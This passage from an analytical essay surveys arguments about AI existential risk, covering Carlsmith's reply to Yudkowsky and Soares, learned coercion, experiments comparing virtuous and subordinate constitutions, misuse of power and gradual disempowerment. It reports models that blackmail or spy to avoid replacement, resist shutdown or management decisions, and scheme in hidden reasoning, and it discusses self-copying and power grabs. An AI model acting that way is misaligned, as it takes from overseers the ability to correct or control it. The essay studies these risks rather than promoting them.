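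Carlsmith also doubts the first premise. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures that want other things. Carlsmith replies that evolution could not have pointed people directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model has concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in its training, so later training can build on them. He also complains that pessimists treat incidents like the strange "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the lack of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. Models that have deceived people or resisted being shut down have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task.

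Still, he finds the premise plausible. One model gave reason for distrust in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, where its private reasoning about whether to cheat kept returning to the words "watchers", "illusions" and "marinade", the last for no obvious reason.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith's main objection therefore grants that the drives are strange. In his view, the argument treats an AI as a future dictator of the universe, which will pursue its long-term aims so hard that any flaw in them is fatal. He agrees that nobody knows how to build an AI that would be safe in that role. But developers can aim for AIs that follow instructions in safe ways. Safety then depends mostly on whether the AI rejects "rogue" options, such as secretly copying itself to outside computers or seizing control, when it has them. The motive for rejecting them concerns the AI's own actions. It need not work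 like a human conscience or depend on the AI wanting the same future as people do.

He compares such an AI to an image classifier. Someone can doctor a picture of a gorilla so that the program labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet the program may be reliable enough for everyday use. An AI with strange drives will behave strangely in some situations. The argument works only if the AI could do enormous harm in some of those situations and its strange behaviour there takes the form of grabbing power.

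In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith adds that people have argued at length that human values are fragile, meaning that a small error in them leads to disaster when a powerful agent optimises for them. He knows of no comparable argument that the motive to reject rogue options is fragile. He also points out that instrumental convergence applies even to an AI with perfect values, because it could do more good if it controlled everything and nobody could switch it off. An AI therefore needs to refuse to seize power even if its values are good.

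The reply has limits, most of which Carlsmith states himself. An AI that also has long-term aims may search for the nearest plan that its refusals don't cover. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict when they will fail. He is hopeful mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe. He thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

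Whether an agent that refuses to disable its off switch is still asocial depends on where the refusal comes from. Suppose the laboratory AI still wants batteries but will not disable its off switch, whatever the gain. If it learned this from trainers who think that nobody should seize power over others, it has a society-derived value and is no longer strictly asocial. But training might instead have left it with a quirk that no human shares, such as an aversion to altering any file with "shutdown" in its name. It would then be both asocial and safe, but only while the files that control the off switch keep that word in their names.

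### Coercion learned from people

All these arguments attribute the danger to something the AI lacks or something alien it has. But an AI could also be dangerous because of what it learned from people.

Researchers at Anthropic put leading models in simulated companies where they faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and many of the models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Some were aware that this was wrong and did it anyway. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) deny that this shows an alien mind. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with each other in four basic ways: sharing as members of a group, deferring to rank, taking even turns, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines rank with price, because one side dictates the terms and the other pays for silence. Sornette and colleagues place it at the far end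 of a range that includes ultimatums, debt traps, unequal treaties and monopolists' take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

On this account, a model trained on treaties, lawsuits and business letters has learned that coercion often works for people who have leverage and few alternatives. The model usually cooperates because most human dealings are cooperative, and training from human feedback strengthens this tendency. But that training makes coercive patterns less prominent without removing them, so a model with few alternatives may do what people do in that position. Sornette and colleagues conclude that dangerous behaviour doesn't require radically alien goals. The risk comes from familiar human strategies carried out faster and on a larger scale, without the institutions and scruples that normally limit them.

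They go too far in saying that blackmail differs from ordinary contracts only in degree. Many legal systems treat it as a crime, and plenty of the writing that models learn from condemns it. They also report no experiments. But their conclusion needs only the weaker claim that a model can learn from people how to coerce and when coercion is useful. This is plausible, because in experiments a little training on insecure code brought out a whole villainous character. A paperclip maximiser would also blackmail people if that led to more paperclips, so we can't tell from a threatening email which kind of agent sent it.

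### Virtuous and subordinate agents

If ordinary human conduct is a risky model, developers might try to give an AI the best human values instead. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, argue that this has its own dangers. They had a language model answer questions, then criticise and revise its answers according to a written "constitution", and they trained models on the revised answers. One constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics, describes a virtuous agent that is honest and just, pursues excellence and has a sense of its own dignity. Another uses Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave" to describe a subordinate agent whose goals come from human authorities. A generic constitution calls for the model to be helpful and harmless.

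To measure existential risk, they asked models whether they would endorse 779 statements on topics such as wanting power or accepting limits on their development. They also placed larger models in simulated offices where management planned to replace them, restrict them or change their goals, and recorded how often the models acted against the decision. To measure ordinary safety, they sent the models harmful requests and ran another set of office simulations, in which managers told the models to approve a plan despite an expert's warning that it was illegal or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of undesirable responses in each test. A dash means they did not train that kind of model.

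| Test | Virtuous | Subordinate | Generic | Helpful only, no constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: risky answers to the statements | 53.5 | 15.4 | 37.1 | 64.7 |
| Mistral-7B: helped with harmful requests | 9.6 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B: acted against a decision | 51.2 | 29.3 | – | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B: signed off a harmful plan | 8.5 | 63.0 | – | 17.5 |
| Mistral-Large: acted against a decision | 42.5 | 20.2 | – | 51.6 |
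| Mistral-Large: signed off a harmful plan | 63.3 | 82.9 | – | 78.2 |

The subordinate models were much less likely than the virtuous ones to resist management and more likely to do harm on management's behalf. Del Pinal and colleagues' explanation is that a system that obeys people even against its own judgement will also obey people who want something bad.

Their title claims more than this. Models trained only to be helpful scored higher on the risk measures than the virtuous ones in all three families, so virtue training can't be what made the virtuous models risky in these tests. Other results in the paper support the title better. When Del Pinal and colleagues trained a small generic model further on virtuous examples, its risky answers rose from 32.3% to 52.9%. The same amount of subordinate training lowered them to 14.6%. When a simulated manager pressed Qwen models over several turns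 to give up some power or resource, the virtuous model resisted most, averaging 5.95 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.83 for the helpful-only model and 3.85 for the subordinate one.

The measures are also broad. They count a model's saying it would like to be more creative as a risky answer, and a polite request that managers reconsider as acting against their decision. At the other extreme, one "virtuous" model learned from emails that the executive who was due to wipe it was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife. The model had been instructed to put business results ahead of ethics. No serious account of virtue recommends blackmail, so the incident suggests that the training had not made the model very virtuous.

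Whatever the percentages, a capable agent with self-respect would want reasons before it let anyone rewrite or delete it. We admire this in people, but if the agent were far more powerful than everyone else, people would flourish only as long as its judgement favoured them. This is Carlsmith's point about perfect values, and it applies even to an agent that learned everything it cares about from human ethics.

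### Dangerous power without a rogue machine

The subordinate agent has the opposite problem, since it is only as safe as the people it obeys. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks that people worried about superintelligence pay too much attention to whether machines will escape control. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wield it.

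Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. According to one historian, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The sect's attacks killed dozens, far fewer than its leaders intended. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would greatly increase the supply of what he calls "apocalyptic competence".

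Safeguards in a single AI don't solve this, because somebody can remove them or build a system without them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made one openly available model far more helpful to anyone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen also thinks alignment research may do harm. Training from human feedback, which began as safety work, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a successful product. Its success helped set off a race to build more powerful systems.

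Nielsen's argument, like the classic one, involves a highly capable AI, but the AI doesn't need an indifferent goal or a drive for power. The argument depends instead on a malicious or reckless person and a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody yet knows of such a recipe. Societies have also dealt with many dangerous inventions as problems appeared, and they could, for example, screen orders for genetic material. Nielsen accepts that responding this way will work for a while but doubts that institutions can keep up. Whether alignment research does more harm than good depends on how much it speeds up AI and how many disasters it prevents, and he doesn't estimate either.

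### Corporations and gradual disempowerment

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggests that people already live with single-minded agents. He was responding to Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. According to Kottke's summary, Chiang thinks we should worry less about superintelligence and more about the machines we have already built that lack remorse and insight: "we just call them corporations". Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his view that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

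Even if Chiang is right about why technology executives find the story so gripping, the story could still be true, because people can fear a real danger for embarrassing reasons. His comparison is more useful for showing that a powerful agent, the corporation, can pursue a narrow goal among people for decades without caring about them. Corporations are tolerable partly because of the law and partly because they act through employees, who care about other things and can refuse an order, leak a memo or go on strike. If AIs did the employees' work, much of this protection would disappear.

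Kulveit and colleagues (2025) generalise this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of their future through ordinary incentives, without a sudden leap in AI or any hostile system. Economies depend on workers, governments on taxpayers and public support, and culture on people to make and enjoy it. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour is in the same position as the laboratory AI once its own refinery has opened, except that no single agent has to plan the change.

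*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible intermediate stage. Before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants subtly distort the values that the teams' work expresses, but such teams win business because they are faster, more and more important work will drift away from human values while people still nominally do it.

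*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws a historical parallel with oil states, which it argues neglect their people because they don't depend on them for revenue. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. But these two countries still show that people can be comfortable and have little say in how they are governed.

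*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related distinction between extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and have no realistic way to win it back. They might still be numerous and prosperous. Gradual disempowerment could lead to extinction, for instance if machines eventually outbid people for land and energy, but that claim needs a further argument.

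Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse and nobody fights back effectively, but people have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck for rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and those it has displaced. He expects this conflict to take different forms in the United States, China and Europe, which have very different institutions. People might also react to the mere expectation of superintelligence strongly enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

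This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it is less reassuring than it may sound. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička says that a revolt could end by strengthening those it was aimed at. Timing also matters. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt is more likely to succeed if soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces with AI will be able to contain a revolution. If they are right, people would have to resist while their labour still matters, which may be before most of them feel any loss.

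### Which argument applies to which agent

The cases below differ in where the agent's values come from, whether it cares about people and how much it can do. Some of the arguments still hold when the agent is not asocial.

| Case | Where its values come from | Does it care about people? | How much power it has | Argument that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | A target that nobody values for its own sake | No | Enough to defeat everyone | The classic argument, in full |
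| Laboratory AI that needs suppliers | The same kind of target | No | Less than the people it depends on | Hidden fraud and pollution; the classic argument only if it becomes independent |
| AI with alien drives that rejects rogue actions | Accidents of training, plus a trained or accidental refusal | Perhaps not | Possibly great | The refusal may fail in a new situation |
| Language model under threat | Human writing, including its record of coercion | Usually, to some extent | Limited, but growing | Sornette and colleagues: human coercion at greater scale and speed |
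| Virtuous AI | Human ethics | Yes | Great | It may overrule people, even for their own good |
| Subordinate AI | Its human authorities | Only as far as they tell it to | Great, but in their hands | Nielsen: people misuse the power it gives them |
| Firms and governments run largely by AIs | Profit, competition and the search for security | Less as they need people less | Great in total, though no one agent has it all | Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment, unless people resist in time |
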